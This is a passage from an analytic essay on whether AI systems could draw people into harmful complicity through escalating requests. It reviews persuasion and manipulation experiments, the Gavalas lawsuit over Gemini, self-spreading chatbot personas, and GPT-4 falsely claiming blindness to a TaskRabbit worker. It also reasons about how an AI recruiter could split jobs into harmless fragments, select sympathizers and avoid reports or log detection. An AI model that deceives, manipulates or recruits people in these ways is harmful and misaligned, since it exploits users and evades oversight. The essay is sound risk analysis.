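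*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants exchanged typed messages with a leading AI model for about seven minutes. In most conversations, the model had instructions to persuade the participant to sign a real petition, on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition, without revealing this aim. In the rest, it discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. The survey then offered everyone the petition. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the campaigning organization and clicked the button to sign.

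In the first experiment, in September 2025, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, it raised the share by 19.7 points. These effects are at least as large as many in earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. In one, called commitment escalation, the model led the participant from shared values to a stated intention to act, and then to an explicit pledge, so that signing would seem consistent. People who had this conversation were 20.6 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had the neutral one.

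Most of those 20.6 points probably have little to do with the ladder. All eight strategies raised signing, from 16.2 points for simply giving people facts about the issue to 23.7 points for letting the model choose freely from all the techniques. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, about as much as the pledges did. The pledges produced about four more signatures per 100 people than the facts did. With roughly 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone could produce a gap of two or three points.

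The experiment also had no group in which the model simply described the petition and asked for a signature. People who had the neutral conversation were asked to sign in the survey, after seven minutes on an unrelated subject. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the pledges with the effect of talking about the cause. A model with no particular strategy might have collected nearly as many signatures.

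The ladder was also purely verbal. In Freedman and Fraser's soap experiment, answering the questions seemed to matter more than agreeing to answer them, and a pledge in a chat is closer to agreeing. The freelancer's client got her to hand over a schedule, an act that has consequences for her. His requests were also weeks apart, while the pledges and the petition all came in one sitting. Signing a petition is also lawful and takes a minute, so few participants would have had a moral objection to overcome.

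An earlier experiment used a real first step with a simpler chatbot, which answered questions about a bank's debit cards. The chatbot asked some people to rate the conversation from one to five stars, then immediately asked them to fill in a questionnaire that would take five to seven minutes. It asked others only to fill in the questionnaire. People who had given a rating agreed to the questionnaire more often. However, the researchers excluded 22 people who had refused to give a rating, so they were comparing a more cooperative group with everyone who got only the questionnaire request. The rating request may have made people more likely to agree, but this comparison exaggerates its effect.

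### People who already agreed

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations increased signing mostly among people who already supported the petition, and changed opinions mostly among people who did not. The strategy that supplied facts was the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. Across the eight strategies, the effect on opinion was almost unrelated to the effect on signing. But with so few strategies, and such similar effects on signing, even a moderate relationship would have been hard to detect.

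The finding about supporters comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication. If it holds, it suggests that these conversations did little to recruit people into doing something they opposed, which is what gradual entrapment requires. The freelancer had no wish to harm her colleague, so a model that is good at getting sympathizers to act might fail to persuade her.

But a recruiter may not need her. In the experiment, a few minutes of conversation led some people who already agreed with the cause to sign when they otherwise would not have. People who would have signed anyway can't explain this effect, because random assignment would have put equally many of them in the neutral group. A recruiter whose software can talk to thousands of people at once could look for those who already resent the company and leave the reluctant ones alone. Some handlers in Europe already do something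 similar by openly advertising arson jobs and waiting for the few who reply. Software would make the search cheaper and could also persuade half-willing people who don't respond to a blunt advertisement.

Recruiters outside the laboratory, however, would first have to get people's attention. The researchers paid participants to sit through the conversation, and they think it may be hard to engage unpaid people as much.

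### More manipulation, no more signatures

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with its Gemini 3 Pro model and 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, personal finance and health. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy, and explicit instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive and was not told to use those tactics. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

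Participants then had two chances to act on their final opinion, one of which cost them money. The researchers explained afterward that the charity, the investment funds and the supplements did not exist.

| Subject | Action in principle | Action with money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition: **more common after talking to the AI** | Donate part of a bonus: no reliable difference |
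| Finance | Ask to see a financial adviser: no reliable difference | Stake a bonus on the chosen investments: **more common after talking to the AI** |
| Health | Ask to see a health adviser: no reliable difference | Give up part of a bonus to try a supplement: no reliable difference |

Talking to the AI made a detectable difference to two of the six actions. The comparison was demanding because the cards were also one-sided. In the health studies, where the AI had no advantage on either action, the cards were unusually persuasive, and participants found the model repetitive and less helpful than on other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made it stiffer on health. India differed from the other two countries on most measures, so a success rate from one population would be a poor guide to another.

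In the policy studies, 30.3 percent of the model's messages contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate people, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only the hidden goal. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups. But the two versions of the model did not differ significantly in how many people signed the petition, or in how many staked their bonus in the finance studies. Explicit manipulation had some extra effect on beliefs about investments and supplements, but the researchers detected no extra effect on what people did.

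Participants tended to change their beliefs and actions less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. Guilt may have put people off, or the model may have used it when someone was already resisting. Either way, an AI could apparently get people to act while sending few messages that anyone would call manipulative. The freelancer's client also works this way, paying on time and asking politely.

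These studies each involved a single session. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, by contrast, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) followed 120 people for a week after showing them a set of manipulative and neutral AI replies. They report that some effects remained at the end of the week and that people who had seen three or more manipulative replies recovered more slowly. Such lasting effects would matter a great deal for a series of escalating requests spread over weeks, but the evidence is weak. Every participant saw every kind of reply, so it is hard to attribute an effect a week later to any one kind. The main outcome is also an index that combines compliance, trust and emotion, so it does not show how many people did something they would otherwise have refused to do.

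### Advice to cheat

None of the actions in these experiments was clearly wrong, but in an older experiment an AI encouraged people to lie for money. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of one was worth 50 pence and a report of six was worth £3, though only a randomly chosen tenth of the participants were paid. Before reporting, most people read a short piece of advice, written either by a person or by GPT-J, a small language model that the researchers had trained on the human advice.

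Honest reports would average 3.5.

| Advice | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| To be honest, from the AI | 4.00 |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.92 |
| To cheat, from the AI | 4.59 |
| To cheat, from a person | 4.58 |

Participants in these groups did not know whether a person or an AI had written their advice, and their guesses were no better than chance. Telling other participants that the advice came from an AI made no difference to their reports, which averaged 4.61. Advice to cheat raised the average claim by about 30 pence, and advice to be honest had no effect.

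The one-sided result suggests that many people wanted a reason to cheat and accepted one from whoever offered it. People who had read advice to cheat rated lying about the die as more justifiable than people who had read advice to be honest (41 versus 28 out of 100). They did not hold the adviser very responsible. The average rating was about 28 on a scale where 100 meant fully responsible, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. But participants gave these ratings after they had reported their rolls, so some may have been justifying a lie they had already told.

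The experiment shows that an AI's encouragement can make people less honest, at least when they gain money by lying and only a research team loses it. It does not show that leading people in small steps strengthens this effect, because each person got one piece of advice and had one chance to lie. A 2026 model might have a larger effect, since current models can answer objections and adapt to the reader, which GPT-J could not do.

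In a newer study of moral judgment, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save others. Some heard an "AI", which was actually recordings played by an assistant, give answers that most people would reject. Others heard six actors give those answers on a video call. The researchers report that people moved toward the AI's answers almost as much as toward the actors' when the AI gave a sentence or two of reasoning, and less when it gave none. A recruiter's software could easily supply reasons. The paper's measure of conformity is confusing because it counts closeness to the answers of an uninfluenced control group as conformity, although the AI's answers were meant to contradict that group. Also, nobody in the experiment had to act on their answers.

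### Robots in the experimenter's role

Researchers have also put a robot in the role of Milgram's experimenter. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), the experimenter was either a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat or a 58-centimeter robot with a childlike voice, and the work was harmless but very tedious. When participants tried to quit, the experimenter went through four prods, starting with "Please continue. We need more data." The researchers write in *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014) that they had expected people to ignore the robot. According to Vice magazine, 46 percent kept working for the robot, compared with 86 percent for the actor.

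*Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also found that about half of participants carried on for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor whether people thought it was acting on its own made a detectable difference. How much authority they thought it had may have mattered more. These findings are relevant to software that has no body.

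*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes an experiment in Poland in which a robot ordered people to give electric shocks. The experiment used the shortened Milgram procedure, which ends at the tenth switch. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of 20 people pressed all ten switches for the robot, as did 18 of 20 for a professor. Those who refused stopped at the eighth switch with the robot and at the seventh and ninth with the professor.

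With 20 people in each group, a real gap of 20 percentage points could easily have gone undetected, so the identical totals do not establish that a robot has as much authority as a professor. SWPS University, where the experiment took place, reports that in its later research on supervised work, obedience was 63 percent to a robot and 75 percent to a person, and participants worked more slowly for the robot. In the Polish shock experiment, again, nobody started at the top switch, so the effect of the rising shocks cannot be separated from the effect of the orders.

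In all of these studies, the robot was also in a university laboratory, and participants knew that people had put it there, so they may have been obeying the university. An AI client that contacts a freelancer online would not appear to represent an institution unless it claimed to, as some human handlers do when they pose as security officers.

### Delaying people who want to leave

A recruit who wants to quit must at some point say so, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model pose as a user, exchange four messages with an app's character and then announce that it was leaving. Across five commercial apps, 37.4 percent of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, with rates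 ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. None of the replies did so in a sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for mental wellness.

The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
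|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Protests that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says it wants to mention one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The promise of one more thing worked best, seemingly because it made people curious. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increases. Some people replied angrily. Among those who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and more than four in ten were polite about it. One offered to come back after eight that evening. Like Milgram's teachers, they found it awkward to walk out, even though they were talking to a program and could leave with two clicks.

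Chatting for an extra minute is very different from carrying out a harmful errand, and most people did leave. The study is more useful as evidence about whether earlier involvement makes people stay. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply was equally effective at keeping people in the conversation after five minutes and after 15. If investing more time made people more reluctant to leave, the reply should have worked better after 15 minutes. However, the ten-minute difference may have been too small to matter, and nobody had done anything they might want to justify or hide.

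The most effective reply, in which the companion had something more to say, also did the least damage to the app's reputation. People who read about a fictional app were much more inclined to stop using it if the companion begged or grabbed the user, but not if it had something more to say. A designer of software meant to keep recruits would learn from this to make them curious and avoid pleading.

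### The missing experiment

These experiments cover different parts of the freelancer's story. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI make increasingly large requests, but only in words and for a good cause. In the die experiment, an AI encouraged people to do something wrong, but only once. In the Polish experiment, a machine ordered people to do increasing harm, but no comparison group started with the most harmful order. No published experiment appears to combine several sessions, increasingly wrong requests, and a comparison group that receives only the final request. Accounts of real users who acted for chatbots cannot show whether the earlier conversations made a difference, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without them.

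In a feasible experiment of this kind, an AI client could hire people online for five short jobs, a week apart. In the first, they would summarize customer reviews of a product. In the second, they would leave out the complaints. In the third, they would write a favorable review of something they had never used, and in the fourth, a false complaint about a competitor. In the last, the client would ask them to reject another worker's good work, costing that worker a day's pay. The other worker would be fictional. The researchers would assign people at random to three groups.

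| Group | First four weeks | Fifth week |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | One honest job, then three increasingly dishonest ones | Reject the good work |
| Harmless jobs | Four honest jobs for the same client | Reject the good work |
| Cold request | No contact | Reject the good work |

Everyone would get the same fee for the last job and the same explanation of what it would do to the other worker. The researchers would count everyone they had assigned, treating people who quit along the way as refusals. If the ladder group refused the last job more often than both of the other groups, the rising dishonesty would be the likely reason. If the ladder group and the group given harmless jobs accepted it equally often, and both accepted more often than people who received the cold request, familiarity with the client would be enough to explain the difference. The group with harmless jobs also helps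 account for dropout, since some people will quit any five-week job for reasons unrelated to conscience, and people who are contacted only once have less opportunity to quit.

If 30 percent of people agreed when asked without any earlier requests and 40 percent agreed after the ladder, the experiment would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That makes just over 1,000 people in all, around a tenth of the number in the Google DeepMind studies. Doubling the number of groups, so that half the participants believed the client was a person, would show whether it matters that an AI is asking.

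The harder problem is ethical, because the experiment works only if participants believe they are about to hurt someone, and those who agree will learn something unpleasant about themselves. Burger faced the same problem and ended his version of Milgram's experiment at 150 volts. Here the researchers could stop the last job as soon as a person agreed to it, explain the deception and pay the full fee. They would still have led people into three weeks of smaller dishonesty. An ethics board might reasonably ask for fewer weeks or milder lies, but either change would make the experiment less like the gradual escalation that worries people.

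## Could an AI lead helpers into complicity step by step

Nobody has run that five-week experiment, but some people have spent weeks or months acting on a chatbot's messages in ordinary life. The best-documented cases come from a lawsuit over a man's death and a study of Reddit accounts, and neither source shows a system planning a series of escalating requests.

### The Gavalas lawsuit

On March 4, 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, over the suicide of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan, who had been using Google's chatbot Gemini. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists the claims as wrongful death and defective design.

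The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* gives the fullest timeline of the allegations. In August 2025 Jonathan Gavalas, who was going through a divorce, was asking Gemini about video games, shopping and travel. On August 12 he began using its voice mode, which responds to emotion in the user's voice. The next day Google introduced a feature that let Gemini draw on past conversations, and soon afterward he paid for a more capable version. His father alleges that this version adopted a romantic persona his son had not asked for, and that by September it was calling him its husband. It also allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

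In late September, according to the complaint, Gemini sent him on a "mission" to a storage center near Miami's airport. It told him to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that would become the chatbot's body, and to stage a "catastrophic accident" to destroy the evidence. He told the chatbot he had gone there with knives, but no truck came. On October 1 it allegedly sent him back for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code that did not work. He died the next day, after chatbot messages that his father says encouraged him to end his life.

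These are one side's claims, but journalists have seen some of the evidence. Joel Gavalas found his son Jonathan's chat logs, which ran to about 2,000 printed pages, and The Wall Street Journal reviewed transcripts for an article republished as To Vima's *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*. The transcripts include some of the messages about Jonathan's death. They also show that Gemini several times described itself as a language model in a role play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story then resumed. NDTV's summary of the Journal's analysis reports more than 4,700 messages, over 1,000 of them in one day, and says the chatbot tried to intervene at least 12 times. Jonathan repeatedly steered the conversation back to the fiction, and Gemini supplied real companies and locations after he asked for them.

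Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had clarified that it was AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times, but conceded that its models are not perfect. A company representative told the Miami Herald that the conversation was fantasy role play, while the complaint quotes a message in which Gemini denied this when Gavalas asked. Both accounts could be accurate, since the conversation went on for weeks. Joel Gavalas also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was unclear whether human reviewers ever saw the most alarming exchanges (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*).

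In May 2026 Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google argues that the complaint is really about the chatbot's output, not its design, and that applying product law to ideas would raise difficult free speech questions. There appears to be no reported ruling on the motion.

If the allegations are accurate, Gavalas went from seeking travel advice to undertaking an armed mission in under two months, and he would presumably have refused that mission in August. But the requests did not rise in small steps, since the first errand outside his home in the published timeline was already a trip to intercept a truck. Before then, he had gradually come to believe that Gemini was conscious, that it was his wife and that someone was holding it captive. He may therefore have seen the mission as a rescue, which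 would make him closer to a dupe than to the freelancer, who understands much better what she is doing. Yet telling a dupe the truth should be enough to stop him, and Gemini's reminders that it was a language model did not stop Gavalas. NDTV reports that they caused him distress and panic, after which he returned to the story.

The record also contains little evidence of a plan. Gemini kept reminding the user that the story was fiction and sent him to a place where there was no robot, which a recruiter who wanted a robot stolen would not do. A simpler explanation is that Gemini generated replies that fit the story so far, and that his messages and its replies both pushed the story further. Edelson thinks the real addresses made the story more convincing. This process can be extremely dangerous to the user even if it would be useless to a recruiter.

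A single case that became known because of its outcome can't show how often such conversations go this way. *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, an Online Journalism Awards entry for the Journal's wider reporting, reports that longer use made delusions more likely and that chatbots often failed to follow their guardrails after prolonged use. Long conversations may well weaken safeguards, but people who are losing touch with reality may also talk to a chatbot for longer, so the sorting problem applies here too.

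### Users who ran projects for a persona

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out how chatbots were interacting with users who seemed to have developed delusions. Most of the relevant users turned out not to be psychotic. They had formed a bond with a chatbot persona, a character with its own name and interests, and had begun to work on its behalf.

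| Month | What the user typically did |
|---|---|
| April | Began using ChatGPT heavily and later reported that a persona had "awakened" |
| May | Introduced the persona on Reddit and posted its manifesto |
| June | Started a project that the persona had proposed |
| July | Posted comments that the chatbot had written almost entirely |

The projects included spreading prompts that would produce similar personas in other people's chats, and saving files from which a persona could be restored, sometimes in another company's model. Users also set up websites and discussion groups, campaigned for AI rights, and published long treatises, many of them meant for the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few of the prompts, and about half produced such a persona.

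Lopez warns that the timing of the phases in the table varied a lot, that they did not always come in this order, and that the order partly serves the narrative. Lopez searched for accounts that fit the pattern, so the post can't show how many people tried one of these prompts and lost interest within a day. Lopez names heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group it is hard to know whether these traits were more common in these users than in other people who post about such things. Lopez also had few full transcripts, and in those the user had often started with a prompt meant to awaken a persona.

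A skeptic could therefore say that people who wanted a mystical companion asked for one and got it. Some of Lopez's own observations support this. Personas that rejected the usual spiritual themes seemed only to mirror their users, and the campaigns for AI rights typically matched something the user already valued. But Lopez thinks most of these users were not the sort of people to start such projects. The cases also suddenly became common around the start of April 2025, just after an update to GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model behind most of them, and users' personalities presumably did not change at the same time. A fashion spreading through Reddit could also produce a sudden rise, though, and both it and the update could have contributed.

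Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, and notes that parasites in nature need not intend anything. The post is reasonable evidence that some people will do months of unpaid work that a chatbot proposes, including work that spreads the same persona to others. It is much weaker evidence of entrapment, because posting a manifesto is rarely a serious wrong and most of these users seem to have approved of what they were doing.

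### Software that hires people

Gavalas and the Reddit users were emotionally attached to a chatbot, but software can also get help by paying people. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model messaged a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents can book people for physical errands, opened in February 2026.

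The TaskRabbit worker was tricked into doing one harmless job. Errand markets make it easier for software to get people to do physical tasks and look at things for it, but collecting a parcel for a fee does not make a person more willing to do anything worse.

### How an AI recruiter would differ from a human one

The recruiter might be an AI system pursuing a goal its developers never intended, or a criminal using such a system, and the two could look identical to the helper.

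Software can wait three weeks between messages at almost no expense, while a human handler loses time with every week of waiting and has to remember which of his forty recruits is behind on the rent. The wait could help, since a requester who immediately asks for more can put people off. Memory also lets a chatbot keep a cover story consistent for months. Users in Lopez's sample credited ChatGPT's memory of past chats with helping their personas emerge, although OpenAI released that feature after the cases had begun to surge.

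But an AI can remember a person without having a plan for her, and a plan that takes months would have to survive developers' frequent updates and replacements of their models. The saved persona files may offer one way around this, since a plain-text description can carry a character from one model to another. It is unknown whether it could carry a goal as reliably.

Software can also fit its requests to each person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiment, the model did best when it could choose freely among all the techniques. A recruiter could use the same flexibility to offer a smaller step to a helper who hesitates. Under the stopping-cost model, this would matter because a helper leaves when the next request is too large compared with everything before it. The personas' projects often suited what their users already cared about, and it is easy to keep people busy with work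 they like. Tailoring is more limited when a recruiter needs a particular file and can't swap it for something the helper would enjoy more.

Chat records could make it harder for a helper to quit. Human handlers who recruit saboteurs have to ask for a video of each crime, but a chat history records every errand automatically, partly in the helper's own words. Once the freelancer has copied the file, she can see how the history would look to her employer, even if nobody threatens her. But the same record shows who asked her and what they told her, which could help her in court. Blackmailing her with it would also end a friendly relationship and might lead her to go to the police. A human handler would then risk prison, while an AI system might lose only an account, so it could have less reason to avoid blackmail. None of the reports on the Gavalas case mentions a threat to expose him.

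Despite these advantages, an AI recruiter usually starts without any authority. Milgram's experimenter stood in a university laboratory, and WorldCom's executives controlled Betty Vinson's salary. People were also much less willing to continue a tedious task for a small robot than for a human experimenter. Affection may replace authority for some users, as it seems to have done for Gavalas. An employer could also give software authority by letting it assign work and rate staff, which would put it closer to the position of Vinson's bosses than to that of a stranger on a messaging app.

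Safeguards and logs are harder to judge. Gemini's interruptions did not end the story, but a human handler would not have interrupted at all. A recruiter who runs a model on his own computers can remove its safeguards, and no outside company then holds the logs. When a company holds the logs, it can search millions of conversations for the same unusual request, which no police force can do with human handlers. This protects people only if someone acts on the results. If Joel Gavalas's allegation about the 38 flags is correct, the account stayed open despite them.

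People can also stop replying. Even the companion apps' most effective reply to a farewell delayed people only briefly. Gavalas and the Reddit users could have closed the app at any point, but their cases drew attention because they didn't. People who lost interest early left no lawsuit or manifesto, so neither case can show how many people would leave at each step.

### Ten thousand approaches

Invented rates can at least show why that number matters. Suppose a recruiter's software approaches 10,000 people. Five percent take the first step, and 70 percent of those remaining continue at each of the next nine steps.

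| Step | People who take it | People who drop out just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | (9,500 never start) |
| 2 | 350 | 150 |
| 3 | 245 | 105 |
| 4 | 172 | 73 |
| 5 | 120 | 52 |
| 6 | 84 | 36 |
| 7 | 59 | 25 |
| 8 | 41 | 18 |
| 9 | 29 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 9 |

About 20 people complete all ten steps and 480 drop out. If 1 percent of the dropouts tell the police or the company that runs the software, there will be about five reports. Assuming that people decide independently, the chance of no report is below 1 percent. These results depend heavily on the invented rates. If 80 percent of people continued at each step, 67 would finish, and if 60 percent did, only five would. If only one dropout in 1,000 made a report, the chance of no report would be 62 percent.

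Five reports may not be enough to expose the scheme. More than two thirds of the dropouts leave before step 4, when they can describe only a client with slightly odd requests. Only 39 drop out at one of the last three steps. They know the most, but they have also done seven or more things they might not want to discuss, so they may be the least likely to come forward. A company that compared the five reports and searched its logs for similar conversations would learn far more than five police stations with one report each.

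A recruiter who needs only one helper is much less likely to be reported. At the same rates, finding one means approaching about 500 people, which produces 24 dropouts and a 79 percent chance that none of them reports anything. Contacting many people at once therefore brings in more helpers but also creates more witnesses.

The illustration also suggests that small steps could be useful to a recruiter whether or not they make anyone more willing, because they hide his purpose from most of the people he contacts. If more than 0.2 percent of the 10,000 people, or 20 helpers, would agree to the tenth request without the earlier ones, he would get more helpers by asking everyone for it directly. But then all 10,000 would learn what he wanted. If 1 percent of those who refused reported him, there would be about 100 reports instead of five, and every one would describe the harmful request itself.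 The gap could be smaller in practice, because many people would delete the message as spam and a few of the 9,500 who ignored the milder first request might report that too.

### Harmless-looking fragments

A recruiter whose main aim is secrecy may not need accomplices. He could divide a project into pieces that look harmless on their own and pay a different stranger for each. The workers would have no scruples to overcome, and if they suspected nothing, they would have nothing to report. The method doesn't depend on self-justification, shame or any of the other mechanisms for which the evidence is mixed. It would also suit an AI system, which can keep track of hundreds of small jobs and combine the results itself. The TaskRabbit worker was duped in this way, and so, in part, were the boys who burned railway equipment in Boryspil.

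For many purposes, an AI system would probably have little reason to spend months turning one person into an accomplice when ten strangers would do the work in an afternoon. This is a serious objection to the idea that gradual entrapment would be an AI system's natural way to get human help.

Dividing the work can also expose its purpose, however. Suppose each worker independently has a 2 percent chance of realizing what the job is for. The chance that none of them does is 82 percent with ten workers, but 13 percent with 100. Some pieces also can't be made to look harmless. And while software can combine documents without human help, someone may have to assemble physical parts and will then see the whole.

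A worker who does find out might stop, or she might start to worry about what she has already done. Fragmented work could turn into gradual entrapment this way even if no one planned the steps, much as unwitting money mules can become knowing ones.

Helpers who know the purpose of the work still matter when it requires judgment about how to achieve that purpose. Vinson had to decide which accounts to alter and by how much, and someone who thought the entries were routine might have altered the wrong ones or asked the auditors for advice. Knowing helpers also matter afterward, when the investigator questions the freelancer. The client needs her to lie, and a freelancer who had been duped would just describe the client's requests.

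Finally, only a few people are in a position to do some tasks. The client can hire anyone to collect press releases, but only an insider can open the restricted folder. If five people have access, the expected number who would complete all ten steps is 0.01 at the rates in the illustration. Contacting thousands of others wouldn't help, because they can't open the folder. The recruiter has to win over one of the five, and the experiments with human requesters suggest that small first steps would improve his chances only modestly. To be likely to succeed, an AI system would need to be far more persuasive with particular individuals than those requesters were, or to work inside a company where the five already take instructions from it.

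## What stops an escalating course

The freelancer could easily have protected herself before she collected the first press release, for example by deciding never to tell a client anything about a colleague. By the time the investigator questions her, she needs help that only other people can give, such as a promise that she won't lose everything if she tells the truth. Most research on remedies concerns people who waste money on failing projects, so its results may not hold for someone whose errands harm a colleague.

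### Before the first step

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways to get people to respond to evidence that a project is failing. The most effective were setting minimum targets that would force a change of policy if missed, making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker, and judging people on how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out.

How well minimum targets work seems to depend on who sets them. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* describes experiments in which senior executives decided whether to drop a failing new product. Letting them write their own stopping rules at launch did little to reduce their persistence. Committing them to a rule set by someone else worked much better, and bringing in a new decision-maker worked slightly better still, but neither completely removed the bias toward continuing. Perhaps people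 who write their own rule set it too loosely or easily grant themselves exceptions.

Suppose the helper with a *q* of 0.5 in the ten-step example sets himself a limit by resolving to refuse step 4. When he gets there, going on would leave him 2 worse off after pay and stopping would leave him 3 worse off, so he will go on unless breaking his resolution carries a penalty of more than 1. The penalty would have to exceed 3.5 for a limit at step 6 and 14.5 for one at step 10. A private promise might be enough at step 4, but he would probably need someone else to enforce a later limit.

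A limit is also easier to apply if it names a kind of act. The freelancer could argue with herself about whether a schedule is "too sensitive", but she can't easily misread "nothing about a named colleague". If S. J. Gilbert was right that people in Milgram's experiment lacked a natural place to stop, a limit like this would give her a place to stop.

The freelancer could also judge each request by where the series is leading. Managers' names and the hours when a colleague is at his desk are unremarkable separately, but together they would help someone get at his computer. Vinson and her colleagues at WorldCom stopped once they had worked out how long the false entries would have to continue. The freelancer can't make that calculation, because she doesn't know what the client will ask for next, but she can ask him to describe the whole job before she starts. A dishonest client will lie, but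 later requests that don't fit his description will then stand out. Nobody seems to have tested whether asking for a description of the whole job makes people refuse earlier.

Research on money offers a similar approach, the real option, which is an investment that buys the right to decide again later, such as a trial run before a full launch. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, found that people who saw the first decision presented this way took later bad news more seriously and escalated less. In these cases, keeping the original decision-maker worked better than replacing her. The freelancer could treat her first month with the client as a trial, with a set date for deciding whether to continue.

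The finding that judging people on how they decide reduces escalation has not replicated well. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed Simonson and Staw's materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of this kind of accountability. They also found none in a second experiment with more people and a stronger version of the treatment. Theirs is the only replication listed in FORRT's record for the original paper, *Deescalation strategies*, so the results on minimum targets and on softening failure may never have been directly retested. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that accountability for the process needs time to work and should help more at later stages. That may be true, but it wouldn't explain why nearly the same procedure produced an effect in 1992 and none later.

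The evidence on making failure less threatening is also mixed. In a test at a functioning organization, Dunegan found that reducing the risk of a project's failure did not make people less likely to escalate. But reducing the risk of failure is not quite the same as making failure less threatening, so the two results may not conflict.

### At a chosen step

A person who sets no limit in advance can still plan when to stop and think. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017) asked some students to write three times, "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" All the students then worked through a version of Staw's scenario. Among the 83 students analyzed, those who had made the plan and received bad news gave less on average to their original division than the other three groups combined (*d* = 0.59).

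But the plan did not clearly reduce investment more after bad news than after good news. Doerflinger and colleagues accept that it may have lowered investment regardless of the results, in which case it made people more cautious without making them better at judging the evidence.

Their next experiment was a better test because it used real money and known odds. Sixty-three students played 40 rounds of simplified poker, much like the game described earlier. Half planned to deliberate if the situation looked unfavorable, and the other half planned to decide quickly and spontaneously. Both plans drew attention to the same moment, so any difference between the groups should come from what people planned to do then. A third experiment added a group with no plan. In all three experiments, people who planned to deliberate were less inclined to stick with a failing course.

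These plans only work if a person notices that the situation has become unfavorable. The freelancer's situation looks fine because the client is friendly and pays on time. She would need a plan triggered by the request itself, such as "if he asks for something I would hide from my manager, I will wait a day before answering".

Waiting may not be enough. In an earlier experiment that Doerflinger and colleagues describe, some people planned to switch strategy on a test if they got disappointing feedback, and others planned to think about how their strategy was going. The first group switched even if their recent results had been improving, while the second group stayed in that case. Thinking is more useful when the right answer depends on the facts. A person who already knows that an act would be wrong may do better with a plan to refuse, because a day of reflection also gives her time to find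 excuses.

The usual advice for failing projects is to hand the decision to someone who has no earlier choice to defend. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* repeated Staw's task with 400 people. After bad results, people who had inherited the first choice gave the failing division $7.0 million of the $20 million available, while those who had made it themselves gave $8.4 million. But those who inherited the choice also gave less after good results, $9.0 million against $11.5 million. They may have cared less about the project, which would help stop a failing one but harm one that is recovering.

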